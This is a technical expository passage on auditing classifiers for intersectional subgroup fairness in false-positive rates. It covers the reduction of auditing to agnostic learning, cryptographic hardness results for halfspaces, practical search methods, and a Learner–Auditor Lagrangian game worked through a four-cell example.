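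Their proof concerns selection rates, meaning the share of people who get a positive label. It carries over to false positives because, once the Auditor removes everyone with true label 1 from the file, the selection rate of those who remain is the FPR. The size of a subgroup is then its share of the negatives instead of its share of the population, so the two violations differ by a factor:

$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g,D)=\Pr[y=0]\times(\text{violation among the negatives}).$$

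Black men are 40 of the 200 negatives, so their violation among the negatives is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The negatives are half the population, so the violation over the whole population is 0.06, and a tolerance of 0.01 for the population becomes 0.02 for the negatives. Kearns and colleagues' corollary for false positives uses the same γ for both, so an auditor has to rescale γ before applying it.

For the first half of the proof, suppose that the classifier flags exactly half of the negatives. Some subgroup makes up a share a of them and has an FPR of ½ + β, so its violation among the negatives is γ = aβ. Now guess "flagged" for every member and "not flagged" for everyone else. The guess is right for members with probability ½ + β. Outsiders must have an FPR below one half, so for them it is right more than half the time. Overall the guess is right with a probability above

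$$a\left(\tfrac12+\beta\right)+(1-a)\,\tfrac12=\tfrac12+\gamma.$$

If the subgroup's false-positive rate is below one half instead, the opposite guess works. Either way, a certificate can be used to predict the classifier's decisions better than a coin toss.

The converse starts from a rule f that predicts the decisions with probability ½ + γ. Its margin over the coin toss has two parts:

$$\gamma=\Pr[f=1]\left(\Pr[\text{flagged}\mid f=1]-\tfrac12\right)+\Pr[f=0]\left(\Pr[\text{not flagged}\mid f=0]-\tfrac12\right).$$

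At least one of the two parts is γ/2 or more. The part for f = 1 is the violation for the people f selects, and the part for f = 0 is the violation for the people it leaves out, so either f or its negation is a certificate with a violation of at least γ/2. The proof assumes G contains the negation of each of its subgroups. Conjunctions do not meet this condition, since "everyone except black men" is not a conjunction, but a learner can get the same effect by swapping the labels in the data.

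An auditor who relies on these two steps loses a factor of two. A violation of γ guarantees a prediction margin of γ, but a margin of γ guarantees a certificate of only γ/2. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, replaced the inequalities with an exact identity, which shows that the loss comes from the proof and not from the problem. Write b for the share of people flagged, a for the share in the subgroup and v for the signed violation, all among the negatives. Then

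$$\Pr[\text{membership agrees with flag}]=ab+(1-a)(1-b)+2v.$$

The terms ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) give the agreement expected if membership and flags were unrelated. When b is one half, they sum to one half, so the margin over a coin toss is exactly 2v. The original argument included only the margin among members, which is v. But a surplus of false positives inside the subgroup means an equal shortfall outside it, so non-members contribute another v.

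Kearns and colleagues' evenly split toy population provides a check on the identity. Suppose each cell has 50 negatives and the classifier flags only black men and white women, so its overall FPR is 0.5. Black men are a quarter of the negatives and their FPR is 0.5 above the average, so v = 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Guessing that the classifier flags only black men is right for the 50 black men and the 100 unflagged people, who make up 75% of the negatives. The identity gives the same 75%, while the original proof guarantees 62.5%.

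The condition that b equals one half matters. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 1,000 negatives, and 30 of those 50 come from a subgroup of 100. The subgroup's FPR is 30%, against 5% overall. Guessing "flagged" for the subgroup and "not flagged" for everyone else is right 91% of the time, but guessing "not flagged" for everyone is right 95% of the time. A learner that maximises plain accuracy would therefore choose the second guess and miss the subgroup. The scores avoid this error because guessing "flagged" for the subgroup totals 30 × 0.95 − 70 × 0.05 = 25, whereas guessing it for nobody totals zero. Few systems in use wrongly flag half of the people without the trait, so a practical audit needs the cost-sensitive form.

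### What worst-case hardness rules out

Learning theorists had already shown that agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for very simple classes. These results also apply to auditing, because the equivalence would turn a fast auditor into a fast learner. Kearns and colleagues conclude that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, there are data distributions on which no polynomial-time audit succeeds, meaning no audit whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. This holds for both selection rates and false-positive rates when the subgroups are conjunctions, linear threshold functions or polynomial threshold functions of bounded degree. Woodworth and colleagues had earlier shown that training a fair linear classifier is hard. The newer theorem covers the more modest task of checking an existing classifier.

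However, the theorem shows only that hard distributions exist. A real dataset of defendants or loan applicants may be nothing like them. Both halves of the equivalence also refer to the same data, so a learning method that does well on a particular dataset can be used to audit it, even if the method fails on others. Kearns and colleagues draw this conclusion too and rely on it for their experiments.

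Nor does the theorem apply when there are few subgroups. The Auditor can then calculate one rate for each, and the work grows in proportion to the length of the list. The trouble is how fast the list grows. Němeček and colleagues counted the conjunctions in five US census datasets:

| Protected attributes | Conjunctions |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1,229 |
| 6 | 47,339 |
| 11 | 11.6 million in one dataset, 18.4 million in another |
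| 12 | 56.0 million |

Even the longest of these lists can be checked in full. The dataset with 12 attributes has 138,554 people, so checking every person against every conjunction takes about 7.8 trillion steps, or a little over two hours at a billion steps a second. But each additional yes-or-no attribute triples the list, so with ten more the same computer would need over 14 years. Kearns and colleagues note that, for groups formed by combining attributes, the number of records needed to estimate all the rates to a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. An auditor can therefore have enough data but not enough time to check every group.

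Judges have worried about the number of groups too. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five black women sued over a seniority system that harmed black women hired after 1970. Hsu and colleagues recount that the court would not let them sue specifically as black women, partly out of concern that protected classes would multiply.

### Gaussian data

Worst-case results don't rule out that auditing is easy on well-behaved data. The best-behaved data in this theory are standard Gaussian, meaning that each protected attribute follows a bell curve around zero, independently of the others. Hsu and colleagues studied selection-rate audits on such data, with subgroups defined by linear threshold functions. Each function divides the space of attributes with a flat boundary and selects one side, called a halfspace.

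Known learning algorithms cannot simply be used with Kearns and colleagues' equivalence. Learners for Gaussian data often guarantee only an error within some factor of the best possible. If the best rule is wrong 45% of the time, a guarantee of at most twice that allows an error of 90%, which is useless for an audit that depends on small improvements over random guessing. Boosting, the usual way to strengthen a weak learner, repeatedly reweights the data, which may then no longer be Gaussian.

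They solved this by fixing the size of the subgroup. When a and b are fixed, the identity above makes agreement a straight-line function of v, so the rule with the highest or lowest agreement is also the subgroup with the largest violation. The Auditor can divide the range of possible sizes into n steps, run a learner at each size on the classifier's decisions and again on the reversed decisions, and keep the best result. Dividing the range into steps reduces the size of the violation found by at most 2/n. The method needs a learner whose error is within a small additive amount of the best possible, and Hsu and colleagues knew of none for halfspaces in general.

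For halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, however, Hsu and colleagues used an existing learner to obtain a polynomial-time approximation scheme on standard Gaussian data. Each of these halfspaces contains exactly half the people, so a is one half and agreement is ½ + 2v whatever share of people the classifier flags. The condition on b is therefore no longer needed. For any fixed ε, the scheme runs in time polynomial in the number of attributes d and, with high probability, returns a halfspace through the origin whose violation is within ε of the worst.

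The exponent in that polynomial grows as ε shrinks, but the paper does not specify exactly how. Even if the exponent were only 1/ε, an allowance of ε = 0.1 with ten attributes would require roughly 10¹⁰ records. The scheme therefore shows only what is possible in principle. It also covers only subgroups that contain half the population, which excludes every small minority.

For general halfspaces, whose boundary may lie anywhere, Hsu and colleagues proved that the problem is hard even on Gaussian data. Their proof relies on the Learning With Errors problem, which cryptographers use to build encryption. In this problem, someone combines random numbers with a secret list, adds a little noise and publishes only the remainders after dividing by a fixed number. The task is to distinguish the published numbers from pure noise, and researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm can do it.

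Hsu and colleagues turn a continuous version of the puzzle into a classifier. They measure each person's position along a secret direction in attribute space, add a little noise, and divide the line into thin strips that are alternately flagged and unflagged. To anyone who does not know the direction, the flags look like coin tosses. But suppose two halfspaces face each other along the secret direction and overlap only within one flagged strip. Together they contain everyone once, and the people in the overlap twice. The whole population's scores add up to zero, so the two halfspaces' signed violations add up to the overlap's, which is positive. At least one of the halfspaces therefore has a real violation.

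An audit that could reliably tell this striped classifier from coin tossing would solve the cryptographic problem, so a yes-or-no answer is as hard to obtain as a certificate. Hsu and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time audit is guaranteed to find a violation even 1/dᶜ as large as the worst one, for any fixed power c.

**Halfspaces through the origin.** The argument with two facing halfspaces fails here because at least one of their boundaries has to miss the origin. In April 2026, Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, found a way round this. They showed that the halfspace through the origin that faces along the secret direction has a violation of its own. The intuition is that a bell curve falls away from its centre, so each flagged strip on that side holds slightly more people than the unflagged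 strip after it, and the small surpluses add up. Under the same cryptographic assumption, they prove two limits on polynomial-time audits of these halfspaces:

- No such audit can guarantee to come within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the worst violation, for any c above zero.
- No such audit can guarantee to return a subgroup with at least 1/poly(d) of the worst violation, meaning one divided by a fixed power of d.

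The 2024 scheme is consistent with both limits because its error ε stays fixed as the number of attributes d grows. With ε = 0.01, if the worst violation is 0.05, the scheme returns a subgroup with a violation of at least 0.04. If the worst is 0.008, it may return a subgroup with no violation. The limit on fractions concerns exactly these small violations, for which the scheme has no guarantee. An auditor cannot avoid the other limit by shrinking ε as d grows, because the running time is then no longer polynomial. Neither paper establishes whether a polynomial-time audit can achieve an error that shrinks with d, but more slowly than about 1/√(log d).

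These limits are asymptotic, so they cannot be applied directly to an audit of a given size. Even when d is a million, 1/√(log d) is about 0.27, which is larger than any possible violation, since none can exceed 0.25. The proofs also leave their constants unspecified. An auditor with 12 protected attributes can conclude from them that no general shortcut exists, but cannot work out how long a particular search will take.

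**From selection rates to false positives.** The hardness results carry over to the FPR because it equals the selection rate when everyone in the hard example has true label 0. The approximation scheme also carries over if it is run on the negatives with the tolerance divided by Pr[y = 0], but its Gaussian assumption must then hold for the negatives, which a Gaussian population doesn't guarantee. Suppose age follows a bell curve and the trait is much more common among older people. The negatives are then mostly young, and their ages follow a lopsided curve. The negatives must also be centred at the origin, so that the subgroups contain half of them.

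An auditor can at least test whether the data have the properties such algorithms rely on, using methods by Rubinfeld and Vasilyan and by Gollakota and colleagues that Hsu and colleagues point to. If the negatives pass the test and the scheme finds no large violation, the auditor can vouch for every halfspace through the origin, up to ε. But race and sex are categories, so they do not follow a bell curve. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that conjunctions are the more natural subgroups for audits and leave a guarantee for them to future work.

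### Searches that people can run

In practice, auditors use methods that lack a guarantee on running time, on finding the worst-treated subgroup, or on both. When a method finds a subgroup with a violation, anyone can confirm the violation in the data by counting. What an auditor may conclude from a search that finds no violation depends on the method.

| Search | Subgroups | If it finds no violation above γ |
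|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | Any list short enough to count | None exists on the list |
| Mixed-integer optimisation, run to the end | Conjunctions or linear thresholds | None exists in the class, if the solver made no error |
| Mixed-integer optimisation, stopped early | The same | Proves nothing unless the solver's upper bound is already at or below γ |
| Regression | Linear thresholds | Proves nothing |
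| Scan | One set of values for each attribute | Proves nothing |

All these conclusions concern the file in hand, and applying them to a wider population takes a separate statistical argument.

Kearns and colleagues use linear regression as a stand-in for the ideal cost-sensitive learner. In the simplest version, the Auditor fits a linear formula that predicts each person's score from their protected attributes, and puts everyone with a positive predicted score in the subgroup. This takes a fraction of a second and can find large violations, but it optimises the squared error of the predicted scores when it should optimise the total score of the people selected.

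In the four-cell example, regression misses the violation entirely. Black people's scores add up to zero, and so do white people's, men's and women's, so the regression gives race and sex coefficients of exactly zero and predicts a score of zero for everyone. Yet black men have a violation of 0.06, and a linear threshold can pick them out by giving one point for being black and one for being male, with a cut-off of two. Adding a column for "black and male" would fix this case, but adding one for every combination brings back the long list that regression was supposed to avoid. Hsu and colleagues point out more generally that these heuristics offer no guarantee, even in principle.

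**Mixed-integer optimisation.** A mixed-integer program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables may take only whole values. Němeček and colleagues use one variable for each attribute value, equal to 1 if the conjunction requires that value and 0 if it does not. Further constraints ensure that a person belongs to the subgroup exactly when they meet every requirement. The solver fixes some of the requirements, calculates an upper bound on the violation of every conjunction that contains them, and discards all those conjunctions if the bound is below the largest violation found so far. When no conjunctions remain to be considered, the one with the largest violation found is the worst-treated subgroup. An auditor who wants only a pass or a fail can instead require a violation of at least γ and check whether any solution exists.

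Linear thresholds make a much larger program because each person needs a separate whole-number variable. Němeček and colleagues tested both conjunctions and linear thresholds on samples of 50,000 people from the five census datasets, with a limit of 10,000 seconds. They treated the true labels as the classifier's decisions and measured selection rates. For conjunctions, the solver finished and established the optimum, and ten minutes gave the same results as the full time. For linear thresholds, it ran out of time but still consistently found subgroups with notably larger violations than GerryFair did. GerryFair is the software that implements Kearns and colleagues' method with regression. It could therefore report that a classifier is fair even though a subgroup exists that proves otherwise.

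In a longer run on the complete datasets, with up to 378,817 people and a 24-hour limit, the linear search typically came within 2% of its final value after a few minutes. That final value was only the best the solver had found, so the true maximum could be higher.

Conjunctions are also easier to interpret, which helps anyone who has to act on the result. In a dataset on travel times, the worst-treated conjunction was white women. The linear subgroup for the same data was defined by a weighted sum of 18 indicators with a cut-off of −1.12, and few people could tell from the formula who belongs to it. But linear thresholds can express every conjunction and many other subgroups, so passing an audit of conjunctions alone is a weaker result.

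Hsu and colleagues warn that even a completed run of a commercial solver can report that no solution exists when one does. These solvers get part of their speed from rounded arithmetic and complicated pruning rules, and either can cause this error. Building solvers that produce a checkable proof of their answer at acceptable speeds is still a research problem. For a list of 56 million conjunctions, an auditor can remove the doubt by checking every one, which takes a few hours.

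Statisticians use scan methods to find unusual clusters in data. Zhang and Neill's *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) applied one to classifiers that output probabilities. The method searches for the subgroup whose observed odds of the outcome differ most significantly from the predicted odds, so it tests calibration rather than false-positive rates. Kearns and colleagues criticise it for considering all possible subgroups at once, which makes false alarms more likely, and for using a measure designed to suit the search technique.

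*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) presents a later scan that defines a subgroup by a set of values for each attribute, such as two ethnic groups and three age bands. The scan starts from a random choice, finds the best set of values for one attribute while holding the others fixed, and then moves on to the next attribute. A mathematical property of its scoring function makes each step fast. Using the size-weighted violation as the score would make each step even simpler, because the scan would only have to keep every value whose people have a positive total score with the other attributes fixed.

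On the four-cell example, a search of this kind that starts from all men compares black men (+24) with white men (−24) and keeps the black men. It then compares black men with black women, changes nothing and stops at the right answer. But if it starts from the whole population, every total it compares is zero, so it never moves. Random restarts make it less likely that the search gets stuck like this, but no number of restarts can rule out that it has missed a worse-treated subgroup.

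*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) includes FPR-Scan, a scan for disparities in false-positive rates. It is a special case of a broader method that can discount a disparity when the subgroup's members are more likely to have the trait being predicted. In one experiment based on COMPAS data, the researchers raised the predictions for a chosen subgroup and checked whether each scan could find it. When the increase was small, a scan with a moderate discount located the subgroup more accurately than FPR-Scan, which scored subgroups with higher reoffending rates above the altered one. Those subgroups' gaps were real, but an auditor using FPR-Scan to look for the altered predictions would have investigated the wrong people.

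## The audit as a maximisation over multipliers

An audit tests an existing classifier. The designer of a new classifier wants it to have low error and to pass the audit, which requires satisfying the constraint for every subgroup in G. Kearns and colleagues treat this as a game in which a Learner proposes classifiers and an Auditor sets penalties, known as Lagrange multipliers, on violated constraints. The Auditor's best move is to run an ordinary audit.

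### The Learner's problem

The Learner has a class H of ordinary classifiers and looks for the best distribution D over them. Write v(g, D) for a subgroup's signed violation, which is positive for a surplus of false positives and negative for a shortfall. Each subgroup again gets two constraints, one for each sign:

$$\min_D\ \sum_h D(h)\,\mathrm{err}(h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v(g,D)\le\gamma\ \text{ and }\ -v(g,D)\le\gamma\ \text{ for every } g\in G.$$

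Kearns and colleagues assume that H contains a constant classifier, which flags nobody or everybody. Such a classifier satisfies the constraints at any tolerance, so the problem always has a solution.

In the four-cell example, let H contain the rules that decide by race and sex alone. Each rule flags either everyone in a cell or no one in it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. Let G contain the four cells and the four marginal groups, which gives 16 constraints, and let γ be 0.02, which allows a surplus or shortfall of 8 people out of 400. The rule h₁, which flags every black man and every white woman, has the lowest error, 0.40, but all four cells have a violation of 0.06. Its opposite, which flags black women and white men, has the same violations. Every other rule except the two constant ones has a larger violation for at least one group. A Learner who must choose a single rule therefore has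 to flag nobody or everybody, and either choice is wrong half the time.

Mixtures give the Learner more options. Suppose D draws h₁ with probability p and otherwise flags nobody. Its error is 0.5 − 0.1p and its largest violation is 0.06p, so p can be at most 1/3 if the violation is to stay within 0.02. At p = 1/3, the error is 0.467. It remains to show that no other mixture of the 16 rules has a lower error within the same limit.

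### A finite linear program

A linear program minimises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The Learner's problem has this form because error and signed violation are both weighted averages over the classifiers in D. If the Learner had to choose a single classifier, every D(h) would be 0 or 1, and the problem would no longer be a linear program. Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco (2026), in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness*, describe the move from single classifiers to distributions as a convex relaxation. The relaxation keeps the single classifiers and adds every mixture of them, so the lowest achievable error cannot rise.

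Most useful classes of classifier are infinite. A linear threshold rule, for example, can have any weights. But a data file has only n people, and two classifiers that label each of them the same way have the same error and the same violations in that file. The program therefore needs only one variable for each distinct labelling the classifiers can produce, and one pair of constraints for each distinct way the subgroups can divide the file into members and non-members.

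There are at most 2ⁿ labellings of n people, so the program is always finite. Sauer's lemma gives a much smaller limit based on the VC dimension of a class, which is the size of the largest set of people that the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d, the number of labellings grows no faster than nᵈ. In the four-cell example d is 4, because the rules can label one person from each cell in all 16 ways, but always give two people from the same cell the same label. For 400 people, the rules produce 16 labellings, while the lemma allows about 1.06 billion and an unrestricted class has more than 10¹²⁰.

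A program with a billion variables is too large to write out, but its solution can still use only a few classifiers. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, prove that an optimal mixture needs at most one more classifier than there are constraints, counting only constraints that hold with equality. The mixture of h₁ and "flag nobody" puts all four cells exactly at the tolerance, so the limit is five classifiers, although two are enough.

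### Multipliers as prices

The Lagrangian combines the error and the constraints into a single number. Each constraint gets a multiplier, which cannot be negative. Write λ↑ for the multiplier on a subgroup's surplus and λ↓ for the one on its shortfall:

$$L(D,\lambda)=\mathrm{err}(D)+\sum_{g\in G}\Bigl[\lambda_g^{\uparrow}\bigl(v(g,D)-\gamma\bigr)+\lambda_g^{\downarrow}\bigl(-v(g,D)-\gamma\bigr)\Bigr].$$

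Error and violation are both shares of the whole population, so a multiplier is the amount of error that one unit of violation counts as. If the multiplier on black men's surplus is 10, each false positive beyond the 8 that the tolerance allows counts as ten mistakes. Under h₁ black men have a surplus of 24, which is 16 too many. The Learner's penalty is therefore equivalent to 160 mistakes, added to the 160 that h₁ actually makes, so L = 320 / 400 = 0.80.

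When a subgroup is within its tolerance, its term is negative and lowers the Learner's loss. With the same multiplier of 10, if black men have a shortfall of 32 under a classifier, the loss falls by 10 × (32 + 8) = 400 mistakes. This can encourage the Learner to overcorrect.

No subgroup can have a surplus and a shortfall at once, so the Auditor gains nothing by pricing both. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, replace each pair of multipliers with a single signed one. Writing s for λ↑ − λ↓, the Lagrangian becomes

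$$L(D,s)=\mathrm{err}(D)+\sum_{g\in G}s_g\,v(g,D)-\gamma\sum_{g\in G}|s_g|.$$

### The minimax equality

Suppose that the Auditor sees D before choosing the multipliers, and that they have no upper limit. If D breaks a constraint, the Auditor can make L as large as they like by raising the price on it. If D satisfies every constraint, no price adds anything, so the Auditor's best choice is zero and L equals the error. A Learner who expects this reply will choose the most accurate D that satisfies the constraints, which is the solution of the original problem. Write OPT for its error. The minimax equality is

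$$\min_D\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ L(D,\lambda)=\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_D\ L(D,\lambda)=\mathrm{OPT}.$$

On the left, the Learner commits to a mixture and the Auditor responds. In the middle, the Auditor commits to multipliers and the Learner responds. The order makes no difference here, although going second is usually an advantage in a game. Kearns and colleagues obtain the equality from Sion's minimax theorem, which applies because L is linear in D and in λ and the players choose from convex sets. Agarwal and colleagues, who set up the same game for a short list of groups, describe L as the amount the Learner pays the Auditor, which makes the game zero-sum.

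The equality can fail if the Learner has to choose a single classifier. In the four-cell example, a Learner who goes first can do no better than L = 0.50, which it gets by flagging nobody. If the Auditor goes first, the Learner can keep L at or below 0.467 whatever the multipliers are. The difference of 0.033 is a duality gap, and it disappears when the Learner can use a mixture of classifiers.

Algorithms that solve the game need bounded multipliers, so Kearns and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a constant C. The two orders of play still give the same value, but that value may be lower than OPT if C is too small.

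### Why the best multipliers are an audit

For a fixed D, the Auditor chooses λ to maximise L. The error does not depend on λ, so only the sum over constraints matters. Number the signed constraints k = 1, 2, … and write eₖ for the amount by which D exceeds constraint k, which is negative if D has room to spare. Let e_max be the largest of these amounts. Then for any multipliers that add up to at most C,

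$$\sum_k\lambda_k e_k\ \le\ \Bigl(\sum_k\lambda_k\Bigr)\max(0,e_{\max})\ \le\ C\,\max(0,e_{\max}).$$

The first inequality holds because no eₖ is larger than e_max and no multiplier is negative. The second holds because the multipliers add up to at most C.

The Auditor can always reach this upper limit. If D satisfies every constraint, the limit is zero, and the Auditor reaches it by setting every multiplier to zero. If D violates a constraint, the Auditor reaches the limit by putting all of C on the constraint that D exceeds by the most. Spreading C over several constraints would average their excesses, and the average cannot be higher than the largest excess.

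The tolerance is the same for every subgroup, so the constraint with the largest excess belongs to the subgroup with the largest violation. Writing V(D) for that violation,

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0,\ \sum\lambda\le C}L(D,\lambda)=\mathrm{err}(D)+C\,\max\bigl(0,\,V(D)-\gamma\bigr).$$

An Auditor who solves this maximisation has completed an audit. If all the multipliers are zero, D passes. Otherwise, the subgroup that receives C is a certificate that D fails, and the sign of its multiplier shows whether it has too many false positives or too few. Conversely, an Auditor who has found the worst-treated subgroup can write down the best multipliers. They don't need to store multipliers for millions of subgroups, because one subgroup, one sign and the number C describe the whole reply. They find the subgroup by solving the two cost-sensitive problems used to audit a finished classifier. A heuristic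 that misses the worst-treated subgroup also gives the wrong multipliers.

Several subgroups can tie. Under h₁ all four cells exceed the tolerance by 0.04, so the Auditor can put all of C on any one cell or split it among them, and L is 0.80 in every case.

The Auditor's choice also depends on how the designer scales the constraints. If the designer instead limits the unweighted gap to γ / α(g), the same classifiers pass, but under h₁ black men now exceed their limit by 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 and black women by 0.40 − 0.133 = 0.267. This scaling breaks the tie in favour of the smaller cells. Agarwal and colleagues allow either kind of constraint, so their Auditor finds the group furthest beyond its own limit, which may not be the group with the largest size-weighted violation.

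### The Learner's best reply

With the multipliers fixed, L is linear in D, so no mixture of classifiers has a lower L than every classifier in it. The Learner's best reply can therefore always be a single classifier. To find it, the Learner needs to know how flagging each person changes L.

Let q_g be the share of all negatives who belong to subgroup g. The subgroup's surplus, as a head count, is its own false positives minus the share q_g of everyone's false positives:

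$$n\,v(g,h)=\sum_{i\,:\,y_i=0}h(X_i)\bigl(\mathbf 1[g(x_i)=1]-q_g\bigr).$$

Here Xᵢ stands for all of person i's features, and xᵢ for the protected ones. The bracketed indicator equals 1 if person i belongs to g and 0 otherwise. For black men under h₁ this gives 40 − 0.2 × 80 = 24, as before.

Adding the ordinary cost of a mistake gives the Learner's cost-sensitive problem. Leaving a person unflagged costs nothing. Flagging person i costs

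$$c_i^1=\begin{cases}-\dfrac1n & \text{if } y_i=1,\\[2ex] \dfrac1n\Bigl[1+\sum_{g\in G}s_g\bigl(\mathbf 1[g(x_i)=1]-q_g\bigr)\Bigr] & \text{if } y_i=0.\end{cases}$$

Flagging someone who has the trait avoids one mistake, so it changes the Learner's loss by −1/n. Flagging someone without the trait (a negative) adds one mistake, and the multipliers increase or decrease the resulting loss. If the Auditor has put a positive multiplier on a subgroup's excess false-positive rate, flagging a negative member adds more to the loss and flagging a negative outsider adds less, because a false positive outside the subgroup raises the overall rate and narrows the gap between it and the subgroup's rate. The Learner can therefore reduce the disparity by wrongly flagging more people outside the subgroup, without helping anyone inside it.

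Suppose C = 10 and the Auditor replies to h₁ by putting all of it on black men's surplus. Black men are 0.2 of the negatives, so the costs of flagging, in units of 1/400, are:

| Person | Calculation | Cost of flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Black man with true label 0 | 1 + 10 × (1 − 0.2) | 9 |
| Anyone else with true label 0 | 1 + 10 × (0 − 0.2) | −1 |
| Anyone with true label 1 | | −1 |

An ordinary learning program can solve this problem if it accepts weights. Agarwal and colleagues give each person the label with the lower penalty, weighted by the difference between the two penalties. The 40 negative black men keep the label 0, with a weight of 9. The other 160 negatives get the label 1, with a weight of 1, even though their true label is 0. The program doesn't have to be designed for fairness or given the protected attributes, because the altered labels and weights contain all the information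 it needs.

The size weight also affects these costs. Under the weighted constraint, a multiplier adds the same penalty for each surplus false positive, whatever the subgroup's size. Agarwal and colleagues' cost formula uses unweighted rates, and it divides each multiplier by the share of the data that has both the relevant group and the relevant true label. Black men with true label 0 make up 10% of the data, so the same multiplier counts ten times as much per person as it does under the weighted constraint. For a minority whose negatives make up 1% of the population, it counts a hundred times as much.

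### Playing the four-cell game

The costs in the table add up to 40 × 9 − 60 = 300 for flagging black men and to −100 for flagging any other cell. The Learner therefore flags everyone except black men. This classifier has an error of 0.55 and an overall FPR of 0.80. At that rate 32 of the 40 negative black men would be false positives, but none are, so they now have a shortfall of 32 / 400 = 0.08. The original violation was 0.06, so the Learner has overcorrected.

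If each player keeps replying to the other's latest move, the game never converges. The Auditor moves all of C to black men's shortfall, and the Learner replies by flagging only black men. Black men now have a surplus of 0.08, so the Auditor moves C back to their surplus, and the Learner goes back to flagging everyone else. Yet an even mixture of these two classifiers would have an FPR of 50% in all four cells. Cotter and colleagues give a geometric example of the same problem in *Two-Player Games*, where the Learner's best reply is always a corner of a rectangle and every corner violates a constraint.

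Suppose that the Auditor instead replies to an even mixture of h₁ and "everyone except black men". Signed violations average in the same way as error rates:

| | h₁ | Everyone except black men | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +0.06 | −0.08 | −0.010 |
| Black women | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.015 |
| White men | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.015 |
| White women | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.040 |

Black men are now within the tolerance, and the worst-treated subgroup is white women, whom both classifiers flag. The marginal groups also exceed the tolerance, but by less, with violations of 0.025 each. The Auditor puts all of C on white women's surplus.

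The next table shows L for five choices by the Learner and four by the Auditor, with C = 10 and γ = 0.02. The Learner's goal is to choose the row whose largest entry is smallest.

| Learner's choice | No price | Black men, surplus | Black men, shortfall | White women, surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.400 | 0.800 | −0.400 | 0.800 |
| Everyone except black men | 0.550 | −0.450 | 1.150 | 0.550 |
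| Even mixture of these two | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.375 | 0.675 |
| Nobody | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| h₁ one time in three, otherwise nobody | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.067 | 0.467 |

The last row has the smallest maximum of the five. None of the Auditor's other options in that row, such as putting a multiplier on a marginal group, would raise L above 0.467.

### Solving the game

We can prove that no mixture outside the table does better by finding multipliers at which the Learner cannot get L below 0.467. Such multipliers exist, and with these multipliers all 16 rules give the Learner the same L.

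Flagging black men gains 60 correct labels and makes 40 mistakes. The Learner is indifferent between flagging them and not flagging them if each mistake has weight 1.5 instead of 1, because 40 × 1.5 = 60. The same holds for white women. Flagging black women or white men gains 40 correct labels and makes 60 mistakes, so each mistake must have weight 2/3. The multipliers must therefore add 1/2 to the weight on wrongly flagging a black man or a white woman, and subtract 1/3 from the weight on wrongly flagging anyone else.

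Multipliers of 1/2 on the surpluses of black men and white women, and of 1/3 on the shortfalls of black women and white men, do this. The terms with q_g cancel, since 2 × ½ × 0.2 = 2 × ⅓ × 0.3. The four multipliers add up to 5/3, so flagging nobody gives L = 0.5 − (5/3) × 0.02 = 0.467. Every other rule and every mixture of rules gives the same L. For a mixture that satisfies the constraints, L can't be higher than the error, because every multiplier term is zero or negative. So no mixture that passes the audit can have an error below 0.467. Drawing h₁ one time in three achieves this error, so that mixture and these multipliers solve the game.

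The answer can also be checked without multipliers. In this population, every mixture of the 16 rules satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(D)=0.5-\tfrac56\bigl[v(\text{black men},D)+v(\text{white women},D)\bigr].$$

The error can fall below one half only if the two cells where the trait is more common have a combined surplus of false positives. At γ = 0.02 that surplus is at most 0.04, so the error is again at least 0.467.

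The Auditor's solution can also be described as a lottery. With C = 10, the Auditor places a multiplier of 10 on black men with probability 1/20, on white women with probability 1/20, and on each of the other two cells with probability 1/30. With the remaining probability of 5/6, all the multipliers are zero. Since L is linear in λ, this lottery gives the same expected value of L as fixed multipliers of 1/2 on black men and white women and 1/3 on the other two cells.

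The multipliers measure how fast the lowest achievable error falls as the tolerance γ rises. For any γ up to 0.06, that error is 0.5 − (5/3)γ, so it falls by 5/3 of any increase in γ. For example, raising γ from 0.02 to 0.03 lets the Learner draw h₁ half the time and lowers the error from 46.7% to 45%. Among the 400 people, allowing one more surplus or missing false positive in every cell prevents an average of 5/3 mistakes. At γ = 0.06, h₁ itself passes. Beyond that point, extra tolerance doesn't lower the error, and the multipliers are zero.

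Only the total of 5/3 has this meaning. The individual multipliers are not unique, because the four cells' signed violations always add up to zero. Multipliers of 5/6 on black men and white women, with none on the other cells, also solve the game. The multiplier of 1/2 on black men therefore does not measure how much accuracy the Learner loses to their constraint alone. Raising the tolerance for black men alone would not change the lowest error, because the limits on black women's and white men's shortfalls would still hold the combined surplus to 0.04.

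Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, object to replacing the game with penalties added to the error, with multipliers chosen in advance. They argue that the right weight for one penalty depends on the others, whereas a constraint means the same thing however many others there are.

In the four-cell example, even the correct multipliers do not single out the mixture that solves the problem. At those multipliers, every rule has the same error plus penalties, including h₁, which breaks the constraints. If all four multipliers are 1% too low, the Learner's best reply is h₁. If they are 1% too high, the best reply is the opposite rule, which flags black women and white men and is wrong 60% of the time. To find the solution, the Learner also needs the Auditor's replies, which rule out every mixture that breaks a constraint.

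### What the bound on the multipliers costs

In the four-cell example, the bound C does not affect the exact solution as long as it is above 5/3. With C = 1, the Learner would play h₁ and incur the penalty. L would be 0.40 + 1 × 0.04 = 0.44, which is lower than 0.467, and the violation would stay at 0.06.

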